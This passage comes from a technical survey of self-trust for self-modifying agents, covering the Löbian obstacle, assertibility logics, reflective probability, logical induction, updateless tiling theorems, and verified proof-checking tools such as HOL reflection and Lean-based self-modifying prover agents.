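Weaver adds these to a theory of arithmetic S, along with an axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. Axiom (6) holds because anyone who has a justification for A can recognise it as one. He leaves out the converse, △A → A, because adopting it would mean assuming that every justification is valid, including those that use the converse itself, which is circular.

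The logic also has to be intuitionistic, which means that "A or not A" isn't automatically a theorem. The reason is a sentence N that means "N is not assertible". If N were true, it would be assertible by (6), but N denies this. So N is false, and by (6) its negation is assertible. The argument stops there, but either of two extra assumptions would take it further:

- With △A → A, the falsity of N implies that N is not assertible. But that is what N means, so N is also true.
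- With "A or not A", either N is assertible or it isn't. If it is, both N and its negation are assertible, and so is a contradiction. If it isn't, N is true, although we have just proved it false. In both cases we can derive that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Weaver still accepts "A or not A" for ordinary statements of arithmetic.

The extended system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and, by (4) and (5), each proof step preserves assertibility. By Löb's theorem, it couldn't prove that all its theorems are true. The agent can then approve an equally strong successor if it follows the rule that whenever A permits an action, △A permits it too.

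Weaver applies the rule to four problems of trust. Some of them came up earlier in the example of the machine M, which may act once it has proved A.

| Problem | What M knows | How M gets permission to act |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | An assistant that uses M's theory has proved A | □A → △A |
| Reflective trust | A proof of A exists but is far too long to write out | □A → △A |
| Reflectively coherent trust | A(n) is provable for every n | ∀n □A(n) → ∀n △A(n) → △(∀n A(n)) |
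| Disjunctive trust | Either A is true or A is provable | A ∨ □A → △A ∨ △A → △A |

Deleting every □ would allow false conclusions. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Deleting the provability symbols turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. Weaver's axioms don't allow this step, because they give no way to get from "if A is assertible, then B is assertible" to the assertibility of "if A, then B".

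The proposal solves all four problems, but it makes the agent act on assertibility, which the axioms barely connect to truth. Weaver notes that the axioms also hold if every sentence counts as assertible. He supplies the connection from outside the system, by proving that if S is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency isn't enough. If S is PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other sentence is then assertible too, so any action is permitted. The designers therefore have to trust that S is sound, and the agent relies on their judgement without being able to prove it right.

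### Weaver's successors that act

Only M acts in the four problems, and the rule above doesn't cover a successor that acts independently. For that case, Weaver adds infinitely many new symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … and an axiom κ_i = κ_{i+1} + 1 for every i. Agent M_i may act only if it proves that the action makes the goal G assertible κ_i times over (three times over would be △△△G).

Suppose M₁ is deciding whether to activate M₂, and can prove that M₂ will then take some action. M₂ acts only on a proof that G is assertible κ₂ times over. M₁ knows that whatever is provable is assertible, which adds one more △, so G is assertible κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ times over and M₁ may activate M₂. M₂ can approve M₃ in the same way, and all the agents reason in the same theory.

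For four agents, the symbols could stand for 3, 2, 1 and 0, and for a million agents they could start at 999,999. A contradiction would use only finitely many of the axioms, so these finite versions show that the new axioms are consistent with S if S is consistent. But no natural numbers satisfy all the axioms together, because a sequence of natural numbers can't decrease forever. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and admits that the system is nonstandard. He thinks this is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes.

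The derivation also doesn't rule out that every agent just activates the next one. The numbers are supposed to decrease along the chain, but they never reach zero, so no agent ever has to achieve G. Parametric polymorphism avoids this because its κ can stand for an ordinary number.

### Not knowing what one knows

Ahrenbach proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that drop introspection, one of the three properties behind Löb's theorem. Both keep the other two, necessitation and distribution, and still allow self-referential sentences. An agent can then know that the bridge is open without knowing that it knows this. In both logics, knowledge is always true, belief is never contradictory, and agents believe whatever they know.

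The stronger logic doesn't let an agent believe φ while believing that it doesn't know φ. The weaker logic rules out believing φ only when the agent knows that it doesn't know φ. Ahrenbach rejects an even stronger requirement, that agents believe all their beliefs to be knowledge, because it would bring back introspection for belief.

Giving up introspection blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but a shorter argument still produces a contradiction about knowledge. Take a sentence U that means "the agent doesn't know U". If the agent knew U, U would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know U. That is what U means, so we have proved U. By necessitation, the agent knows U, which is a contradiction.

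This is a version of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960. It uses only necessitation and the principle that whatever is known is true, and Ahrenbach keeps both. Ahrenbach's logics are consistent without sentences like U, but so are the standard logics they are meant to replace. The paradox doesn't apply directly to belief, because beliefs can be false, but for the same reason the axioms about belief don't give an agent grounds to trust a successor's beliefs.

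Alexander (2020) shows in *Self-referential theories* that a theory must be untrue if it states that it is true, states exactly which program generates it, and includes a few mild further axioms. He also constructs families of true theories that barely avoid this combination. An agent might therefore be able to affirm its own truthfulness if it gives up a different piece of knowledge, namely exactly which program it is. This doesn't help a Gödel machine, because its axioms describe its initial code bit by bit.

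### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What the agent trusts | What it gives up | Could a rational agent believe the axioms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded tower | Everything the next theory proves | Soundness, since it concludes that ZF is inconsistent | Not if it has good reason to think ZF is consistent |
| Tower of sound theories | The next theory's claims that a single counterexample would refute | Trust in claims that something will eventually happen | Yes, since they are all true |
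| Parametric polymorphism | What its own theory proves, while κ > 0 | A guarantee without a time limit | Perhaps, since they are true for every κ, but κ has no clear meaning |
| Assertibility logic | That whatever is provable is assertible | The step from "assertible" to "true", and part of classical logic | Yes, if it accepts the notion of a perfect justification |
| Weaver's acting successors | The next agent's proofs about the goal | Ordinary numbers as values for the new symbols | Only if it accepts numbers that decrease forever |
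| Ahrenbach's logics | The truth of its own knowledge | Knowing what it knows | Not together with the sentence "I don't know this sentence" |

The tower of sound theories seems the most promising option for a machine that rewrites itself. Its axioms are true, and its restriction still allows safety conditions and discounted rewards. But each agent needs a slightly different theory from its parent's, and someone has to choose the tower in advance. A Gödel machine using the tower would also still face its second difficulty, proving that switching is strictly better than continuing with its old searcher.

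In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares called these results partial solutions and considered the problem open. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that work on agents that act on proofs "faced serious obstacles", and turns to agents that maximise expected utility instead.

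## Does reasoning with probabilities restore self-trust?

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its own proofs, but an agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need a proof before it acts. The delivery robot that had to reject a successor with a better fallback could accept it on this basis. The rewrite was worth 0.64 if the successor's proofs were sound and 0.56 if a faulty proof misled it on days with roadworks, compared with 0.60 for the present fallback. The robot would therefore accept the rewrite if it were more than 50% sure of the successor's proofs. If it were 99% sure, it would value the rewrite at 0.99 × 0.64 + 0.01 × 0.56, or about 0.639.

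The robot still needs a sound way to arrive at the 99%. Its successor reasons as it does, so the robot needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities, and such statements can produce paradoxes too. The robot might also have good reason to trust its present reasoner but no good reason to replace it with another.

### Where the proof of Löb's theorem breaks down

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities. We can see why by replacing "φ is provable" with "my probability for φ is at least 0.99".

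An agent that knows its own probabilities fairly well is certain that its probability for the contradiction 0 = 1 is below 0.99. It is therefore also certain that "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 0.99, then 0 = 1", because it is certain that the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent would have to be certain that 0 = 1, and it isn't. Peano arithmetic can't prove the corresponding statement, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because it can't prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

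Introspection is the property that fails. An agent that assigns φ a probability of at least 0.99 may be certain only that this probability is at least 0.989, or at least 0.9899. The gap can be as small as we like but not zero, and Löb's proof requires it to be zero.

### A language that contains its own probabilities

The logician Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. Such a language can still contain a nearly exact description of the probabilities assigned to its sentences. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described this result in a 2013 draft paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

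Let P(φ) be an agent's probability for φ, and let P('φ') be the expression for that probability in the agent's own language. P has to be coherent, which means that we could obtain it by giving weights to all the possible worlds (logicians call them models) and adding up the weights of those in which φ is true. The paper's reflection principle says that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

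if a < P(φ) < b, then P( a < P('φ') < b ) = 1

For example, an agent that assigns a probability of 0.62 to "the bridge is open" is certain that this probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and between 0.6199 and 0.6201, but it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.62.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why the principle can't also hold in the other direction. Let G be a sentence that means "my probability for G is below 1". If P(G) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. P(G) must therefore be 1, which means the agent is certain that P('G') is below 1. A two-way principle would then require P(G) to be below 1, which is a contradiction. The one-way principle allows P(G) = 1.

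Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, uses the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call it H.

| If P(H) were | The agent would be certain that | P(H) would then have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Its probability for H is below 0.3, so H is true | 1 |
| 0.4 | Its probability for H is above 0.3, so H is false | 0 |
| 0.3 | Its probability for H is extremely close to 0.3 | Anything from 0 to 1, including 0.3 |

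The only stable probability is 0.3. The agent then assigns a 30% chance that its probability is very slightly below 0.3.

The proof that a suitable P exists does the same for all sentences at once. Each possible assignment of probabilities determines a set of permitted responses, as in the last column of the table. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment is among its own permitted responses.

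The proof doesn't include a method for computing this assignment. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

### What such an agent can't believe about itself

The reflection principle describes the agent from outside. The agent is certain of each particular case that applies to it, but it can't be certain of the principle in general. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that if P obeys the principle, it must give probability zero to the statement that P is coherent and obeys a version of the principle written in the agent's own language. The agent therefore can't be even 1% sure that it reasons well in this sense. The result came from an attempt to give an agent a small initial trust in its own principle and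 strengthen that trust step by step, an approach the proof rules out.

The agent also has strange beliefs about numbers. It is certain of the sentence G above, so it is certain that its probability for G is below 1. The reflection principle also makes it certain that this probability is above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. No ordinary number is below 1 but above all of these. *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that every coherent P that obeys the principle gives probability zero to the claim that only the ordinary natural numbers exist, so the agent is sure that there are infinitely large ones too. The post traces this to countable additivity, a standard rule of probability that lets the agent combine infinitely many certainties into one. Without that rule, a similar P can describe the ordinary numbers.

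These beliefs affect what the agent does. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions a report by Fallenstein called *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*. Here is a reconstructed version of the paradox. Suppose a series of agents share the same P, and each agent presses a button unless it is at least 99% sure that a later agent will. Let Qₙ mean that some agent after step n presses the button.

1. Suppose P(Q₁) is below 0.99.
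2. If someone presses after step 2, someone presses after step 1, so P(Q₂) is also below 0.99.
3. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to the statement that P('Q₂') is below 0.99. In that case the agent at step 2 presses the button.
4. So P(Q₁) is 1, which contradicts the first line.

P(Q₁) is therefore at least 0.99, and the same argument works for every other step. All the agents wait, so nobody ever presses the button. Their beliefs don't contradict each other, because they allow for someone pressing the button at an infinitely large step.

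Readers of Yudkowsky's announcement found a further problem when they tried to use P to make decisions. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.1 to a sentence K about its own probabilities. Option B pays 5. Option A pays 10 if K is false and nothing if K is true, so it should be worth 9. But the reflection principle allows the agent to be certain that it will choose B, and to think that K would be more than 50% likely if it chose A. Option A then seems to be worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it expected. The principle doesn't sufficiently restrict the agent's beliefs about actions it is sure it won't take, and rewriting its own code could be one of those actions.

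So P lets an agent believe its own probabilities as precisely as it likes, but it doesn't provide grounds for installing another reasoner.

### Prices for mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that a computer could run, given enough time. The algorithm receives theorems from a slow theorem prover and each day assigns probabilities to sentences, including many the prover hasn't settled yet.

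The probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If φ costs 40 cents and "not φ" costs 45 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 85 cents and get a dollar whichever is true. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices against which no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The logical induction algorithm simulates such traders and sets prices that leave them almost nothing to gain.

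The traders' orders have to change gradually as prices change. Otherwise, for a sentence that means "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents", traders could switch abruptly from buying at 49 cents to selling at 50, and no price would be stable. With gradual orders there is always a stable price, and for sentences of this kind it approaches 50 cents as the days pass.

A logical inductor can learn to trust PA in a limited way. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as the day number n increases. Its probability that PA has no such proof of any length stays below 1. The limited statement might be enough for the delivery robot, whose successor will never have time to find a proof longer than some limit. The result also covers consistent theories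 stronger than PA, such as ZFC, so a logical inductor doesn't need its successors' theories to get weaker.

### Trusting tomorrow's beliefs

A logical inductor also learns to trust its own later beliefs. Suppose it will assign φ a probability of either 0.97 or 0.20 after a long calculation, and it now gives the first outcome a 40% chance. Its probability for φ today should be 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.20, or about 0.51. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's present probabilities come to match its expected later ones.

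Their self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, it says

E_now( φ | P_later(φ) > p ) ≳ p

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". If the inductor learned that it would later be more than 95% sure of φ, it would already be at least 95% sure of φ today. This resembles the soundness schema, with a high later probability in place of a proof.

The exact theorem is

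E_n[ 1(φ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φ) > p) ] ≳ p · E_n[ Ind(P_f(n)(φ) > p) ]

Here n is today, f(n) is a later day, and E_n is today's expected value. The term 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. Ind is a gradual version of a yes-or-no test. With p = 0.95, for example, it might be 0 while the later probability is at most 0.95, then rise steadily to 1 as that probability reaches 0.97.

The test has to be gradual because of sentences like "on day f(n), my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the inductor learned today that the later probability would be 0.5 or more, it would know that the sentence was false, so it shouldn't defer to its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a reasoner with very precise access to its later beliefs could improve on them. The gradual test limits that precision, so the theorem still holds for such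 sentences.

In this theorem, the later beliefs come from the same algorithm after it has run for longer. If the robot replaces the algorithm with a different one, the theorem doesn't cover the new one's beliefs. It also doesn't cover how a successor will act on its beliefs, since two robots with the same probabilities could have opposite goals.

The theorem also describes only the long run. It would still hold if the inductor's beliefs were worthless for the first million days, and no general method can calculate when they become reliable. But a robot has to decide on a particular day whether to make a rewrite. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is impractical and doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next. An agent can use logical induction to justify believing its reasoner, but it needs a separate argument to justify replacing the reasoner.

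### Agents with no reason to modify themselves

Several researchers have looked for that argument. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists two posts from about 2018 by a researcher with the username Diffractor, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* and *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched proofs of three tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it doesn't prefer to modify that version.

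An ordinary expected-utility maximiser may fail this test. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so the agent refuses. An agent that foresees this before the toss would want to rewrite itself so that it pays.

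Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses the response the agent would have committed to before it observed anything. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses the agent's responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. The first theorem assumes that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on whether it modified itself to produce it. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour and utility without it, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

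But this agent decides everything in advance, so it never has to trust a later decision. The older version, UDT 1.0, works out each response separately, which is closer to how a real agent would have to reason, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice is 90% likely to be red, it expects $4.50 on average from red and only $1 from green, so it chooses red. It would have done better to rewrite itself to choose green both times.

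The second theorem simply assumes that the agent has no such coordination problems. Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying, because the agent's trust in itself comes almost directly from the assumption. For the third theorem, they require the agent to reason about its own decision procedure:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later response by self-modification is worth the same as giving that response anyway |
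| Limited self-modification | Each modification changes exactly one other response, and can't force further modifications |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects its best choice to be worth at least as much as if it already knew what that choice was |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that its best response to one observation still fits with its best response to another |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, but not which actions it will choose |

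Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The result is consistent with the Vingean principle, because the agent doesn't have to predict its later choices. Demski and colleagues admit that the third assumption comes close to breaking that principle. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

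All three theorems conclude that the agent has no positive reason to modify itself. This serves one of the paper's main aims, which is to keep an agent from removing its safeguards, but it doesn't help improve a robot's reasoner. If a Gödel machine were in the same position, every target theorem that required a strict gain would be false, and the machine would never rewrite anything. The theorems also leave out the main reason to install a better reasoner, because the model ignores the time and computation that thinking takes. A faster reasoner that chose the same actions would have the same value as a slow one.

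Demski and colleagues want to replace the idealised probabilities in these theorems with logical induction, but there are two problems. UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. UDT also needs probabilities for complete descriptions of the agent's beliefs, which are far longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability to so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction to address the second problem. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to combine UDT with logical induction didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

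Demski nevertheless told a reader of the 2024 call for collaborators that the Löbian approach to tiling no longer seemed interesting, because probabilistic results could probably be strong enough with less suspicious-looking solutions. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to be useful when agents cooperate. The programme also produced a small tiling result by James Payor and a lecture series by Demski in 2025. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to be the main difficulty for agents that reason with probabilities. But the 2025 theorems avoid it by making strong assumptions about how well the agent can judge its own choices, and they don't yet justify replacing the agent's reasoner.

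### Estimates that remain open to revision

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from an informal kind of reasoning that mathematicians already use. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know of no connection between x being prime and x + 2 being prime, we can multiply the two probabilities and estimate that there are about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes below N that differ by 2. For N = 1,000,000, this gives about 5,200 pairs.

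The estimate can be revised. The same reasoning predicts 5,200 prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Once someone points this out, we should drop the estimate of 5,200. For x and x + 2, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

Christiano and colleagues want to formalise this as a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. It always gives an answer, which later arguments can change, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof.

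This suggests a way for an agent to trust itself that Löb's theorem doesn't obviously block. The agent could presume that its estimates are right on average until it found an argument that they were biased in a particular direction. It wouldn't have to prove this, or even hold it as a fixed belief. It could also use the estimator to directly estimate the expected utility of running new code, so these estimates could in principle justify replacing the reasoner as well as believing it.

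However, searching for rewrites would weaken this presumption. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 rewrites that are all worth nothing, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2 on average, so the agent will install a worthless rewrite that looks excellent. Although its estimates are right on average, its estimate for the rewrite it chooses will tend to be too high. A good estimator would have to recognise this bias and lower that estimate.

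Nobody has found a satisfactory estimator yet. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no estimator with all six. A simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and we can prove nothing else about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so their estimates should add up to 1, but the candidate estimates each product at 1/2, for a total of 2.

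Even a good estimator could become less accurate after processing a valid argument, for example if the argument revealed only one of two errors that had cancelled each other out. An agent that relied on estimates would therefore have to decide when it had considered enough arguments to risk a rewrite. A Gödel machine doesn't face this decision, because it can act as soon as it has one valid proof.

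## Has a self-modifying agent that demands proof been built?

As far as published work shows, nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. Researchers have built several of its parts separately, including languages in which a running program can rewrite itself, proof checkers that have been proved correct, and programs that find difficult proofs. No published system has combined such parts, proved a target theorem about itself and then carried out the rewrite.

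### What a complete machine needs

A complete machine needs four things:

- axioms that correctly describe its hardware and its own code
- axioms about its environment, and a formula for its goal
- a searcher that can find target theorems within the machine's lifetime
- a checker that accepts only valid proofs

The checker is the closest to being finished. People write computer-checked proofs with programs called proof assistants. Many of these keep the rules of logic in a small core called the kernel. Other parts of the program can suggest steps, but only the kernel can create a theorem, so a bug elsewhere can't get an invalid proof accepted, though it may block a valid one.

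HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, whose statements can be about functions and sets as well as numbers. Its kernel has only about 400 lines of code. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this kernel that left out the rules for making definitions. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* adds those rules and also proves that a working kernel, written in the programming language CakeML, implements the logic correctly.

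These results don't contradict Gödel's theorem, because the soundness proof assumes a universe of sets that obeys the axioms of set theory. HOL can't prove that such a universe exists, since it would then prove its own consistency. So even a very well verified checker depends on an assumption it can't prove.

### A language for rewriting running programs

The most direct attempt to build a Gödel machine came from Schmidhuber's own group. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber found parts of the original design hard to implement (*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, 2011). For example, the target theorem compares two values of `switchbit` but doesn't mention the switchprog that the bit triggers.

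They solved this with continuations. A continuation is an explicit list of what a program will do next. Suppose a program is calculating (2 + 3) × 4 and has just finished the addition. Its continuation is "multiply by 4", and the result will be 20. If the program can replace its continuation with "multiply by 5", the result will be 25. The revised target theorem compares two continuations:

```
u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog})  >  u(s, {run scheduler})
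```

Here s is a state the machine expects to be in before time t, and running the scheduler means carrying on as before.

As in the original design, the machine evaluates both sides with its present utility function. But it takes the model of the environment from the state it is evaluating, because it updates that model as it learns. It seems a switchprog could therefore score well by giving the delivery robot a map that wrongly shows every customer living next door. To prevent this, the machine would need a further rule for which changes to the model count as learning.

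Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggest two ways to search. The machine can derive theorems from its axioms until one has the right form, as in the original design. Or it can start with a candidate switchprog, copy its own state into a protected area, and simulate running with and without the switch until it can show which is better. If time t arrives first, it tries another candidate. The second method suits changes whose effects appear quickly, but simulating the rest of the machine's life would normally take too long.

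To run such a machine, they needed a language in which a program can inspect and change itself at any moment. They describe one in a chapter of Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). The language stores a program's code, the values of its variables and its continuation (what it will do next) all as linked pairs of memory addresses, so the ordinary instructions for reading and changing pairs also work on the running program. Another instruction, `swap-continuation`, replaces the program's current continuation with a different one.

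Each step of the interpreter took about 20 nanoseconds on an average 2009 PC. A program could stop and inspect itself after any step, which gave it about 50 million opportunities per second. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also specify how much memory each basic function uses, which helps with proofs about the machine's limited resources.

Earlier languages of this kind used a "reflective tower", in which each interpreter runs the one below. A program could change the interpreter above it, but a real tower has to end in an interpreter that no program can change. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber use a single interpreter with 21 basic functions, which programs can't alter. These functions play the same role as the processor's instructions in the original model, so they don't prevent total self-reference, but they do stop the machine from making its own interpreter faster.

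In MIRI's 2013 interview, Steunebrink said he considered the problem of self-inspection solved. A finished version of the system, called Sleight, could translate programs from the language Scheme and run several at once. A program could easily disable itself, but it couldn't crash the virtual machine it ran on.

The proof searcher was much less advanced. Steunebrink was still working on describing the language's rules inside a program written in that language. Without that description, the machine has no axioms about its own behaviour and can't begin a proof. Steunebrink also saw Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. The two publications and the interview don't report any target theorem that the system proved.

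Steunebrink wasn't optimistic about simply starting a Gödel machine and waiting for it to improve, and thought people might have to raise such systems more like children, with regular tests and corrections. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) later took a different approach with Holon, a system that reasons about a whole from the properties of its parts. They still require that the system can work out whether a desired property will be preserved.

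### Trust between provers

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent knows that φ is provable but can't infer φ from that. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool that makes this inference in HOL4, another proof assistant for higher-order logic (*Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, 2015).

The tool works with two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 proves its theorems. Inner HOL is a description of the same logic, stored as data inside outer HOL. For example, `Suc x` in outer HOL is the number after x, while its counterpart in inner HOL is a small tree of symbols containing the names "Suc" and "x".

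Suppose outer HOL has proved that inner HOL contains a proof of φ. The tool then reaches φ as follows:

1. By the soundness theorem for inner HOL, the inner version of φ is true in every model, meaning every interpretation of the symbols that satisfies the axioms.
2. The tool constructs a particular model in which the inner symbols have their outer meanings. For instance, "Suc" stands for a copy of the real function that adds one.
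3. The tool proves that the inner version of φ is true in this model exactly when φ is true.
4. So φ is true.

The tool produces a new HOL4 proof of the match in step 3 for each φ. A bug in the tool could make it fail but couldn't make it produce a false theorem, because the HOL4 kernel checks every step.

The model in step 2 has to contain a copy of almost everything in outer HOL, so it needs an enormous universe of sets, which Fallenstein and Kumar assume exists. They try to make this assumption no stronger than assuming a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that standard set theory can't prove it exists.

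The universe can't contain a copy of itself, so inner HOL can't use the same assumption to trust a third copy of the logic. Trust therefore goes only one way, much as PA+1 can trust PA but PA can't trust itself. An agent that relied on this step alone could approve a successor, but that successor couldn't approve another the same way.

Fallenstein and Kumar therefore extended the tool to support model polymorphism, a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves. They assume an infinite series of large cardinals instead of one, which lets the same kind of reasoning be used many times. They aim to prove that a system will always satisfy some safety property, even if it replaces all of its software, including the part that makes replacements. This is the closest anyone in this line of work has come to mechanising trust between equally strong provers. Fallenstein and Kumar say it lessens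 the asymmetry. The tool contains no agent that looks for rewrites or compares their utility.

Building the tool revealed a problem that the theory hadn't predicted. According to MIRI, the most important difficulty came from HOL's own polymorphism, which is a different idea from model polymorphism. HOL's polymorphism lets one definition, such as "list", cover lists of numbers, lists of true-or-false values and so on. The tool has to handle each version that appears in φ separately and never confuse two of them. MIRI announced that the next step would be to build toy models of agents in HOL.

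### Changing a language only with a proof

Computational reflection is the ability of a running program to inspect and modify itself, including the rules by which it runs. *Bio-Reflective Architectures for Evolutionary Innovation* (Hickinbotham and Stepney, 2016) describes two extremes. Procedural reflection allows unlimited changes but leads to an infinite regress of programs that run programs. Declarative reflection guides changes with measures chosen in advance, which limits what can change.

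Unlimited reflection makes programs very hard to reason about. Normally, a programmer can replace `x + x` with `2 * x` without changing the result. If another part of the program can read the code, it might count the plus signs and behave differently after the replacement. Amin cites Mitchell Wand's result that in one such language, two expressions are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from variable names, so even the simplest improvements can't be justified in general.

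Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring a proof for each change. A person, a language model or a search program submits the change with its proof, and a small trusted checker decides whether the proof is valid, so nobody has to trust the proposer. Amin thinks the idea has become practical because proof checkers have improved and language models can now write both the changes and the proofs.

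In Amin's tower of interpreters, programs can change the rule for applying a function to its inputs. Ordinarily, `(+ 1 2)` applies `+` to 1 and 2 and gives 3, but `(2 3 4)` makes no sense because 2 isn't a function. A proposed change multiplies the first item by the rest when the first item is a number, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24.

Before accepting the change, the gate requires a proof, checked in Lean, that the new language is a conservative extension of the old one. Roughly, the change may give meaning to expressions that had none, but it must not alter existing results. The gate accepts this change because existing results stay the same; for example, `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result, so `(+ 1 2)` would give 6. The gate rejects it because no valid proof exists.

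This property holds after any number of accepted changes. If version 2 keeps all of version 1's results, and version 3 keeps all of version 2's, then version 3 also keeps all of version 1's. Each proof can therefore cover only the change being made.

Proving that a change preserves something is much easier than proving that it is useful. Amin's gate needs no facts about the outside world and no estimate of what the system would otherwise have found. But it would accept the new multiplication rule even if no program ever used it. It could also protect mistakes, because correcting one can change an existing result. If the original language gave 4 for `(+ 1 2)`, the gate would reject the correction. A designer can choose a different property for the gate to protect, such as freedom from certain kinds of crash, but then has to decide which properties matter.

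### Agents that rewrite how they search for proofs

The agents in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* prove theorems and rewrite their own code. The first agent asked a language model for a proof and checked it once. Over 15 generations, the agents rewrote their instructions to the model, their tools and their procedure for handling failed proofs.

The researchers tested selected agents on 244 problems from miniF2F, a collection of mathematics problems stated in a formal language, many of them from competitions. These problems played no part in selecting the agents. The first agent solved 31 and the best later one solved 110. In a comparison run where the practice problems never changed, the better of the two agents they tested solved 78. They did each run only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

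The successful agents mostly learned to use Lean's error messages. They wrote a complete proof, read the errors and tried again. They also built tools to check whether a theorem they wanted to cite existed, since language models often invent plausible theorem names.

Two very different statements are involved here:

| Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| This competition problem has the following solution | A proof checked by Lean |
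| The rewritten agent will solve more problems than the old one | Scores on practice problems |

The agents never try to prove a statement of the second kind, the only kind that could serve as a target theorem. Plausible rewrites can also turn out badly. For example, one agent allowed itself up to twelve attempts to repair each proof but solved only 26% of its practice problems. Long records of earlier errors tended to use up the time and space available for writing the next proof.

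A proof that a rewrite was useful would have to predict such effects. It would need axioms about which problems will come up and how the language model will respond to new instructions. The model runs on a remote server, and the agents can't read or change it. They also can't change the program that checks proofs and awards scores, so they are fixed-code agents.

### Is automated proving still too weak?

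For a long time, an obvious objection to the Gödel machine was that computers were too bad at finding proofs. Even in 2013, Steunebrink wondered how theorem provers would handle statements about a running program that had limited resources and contained the prover itself.

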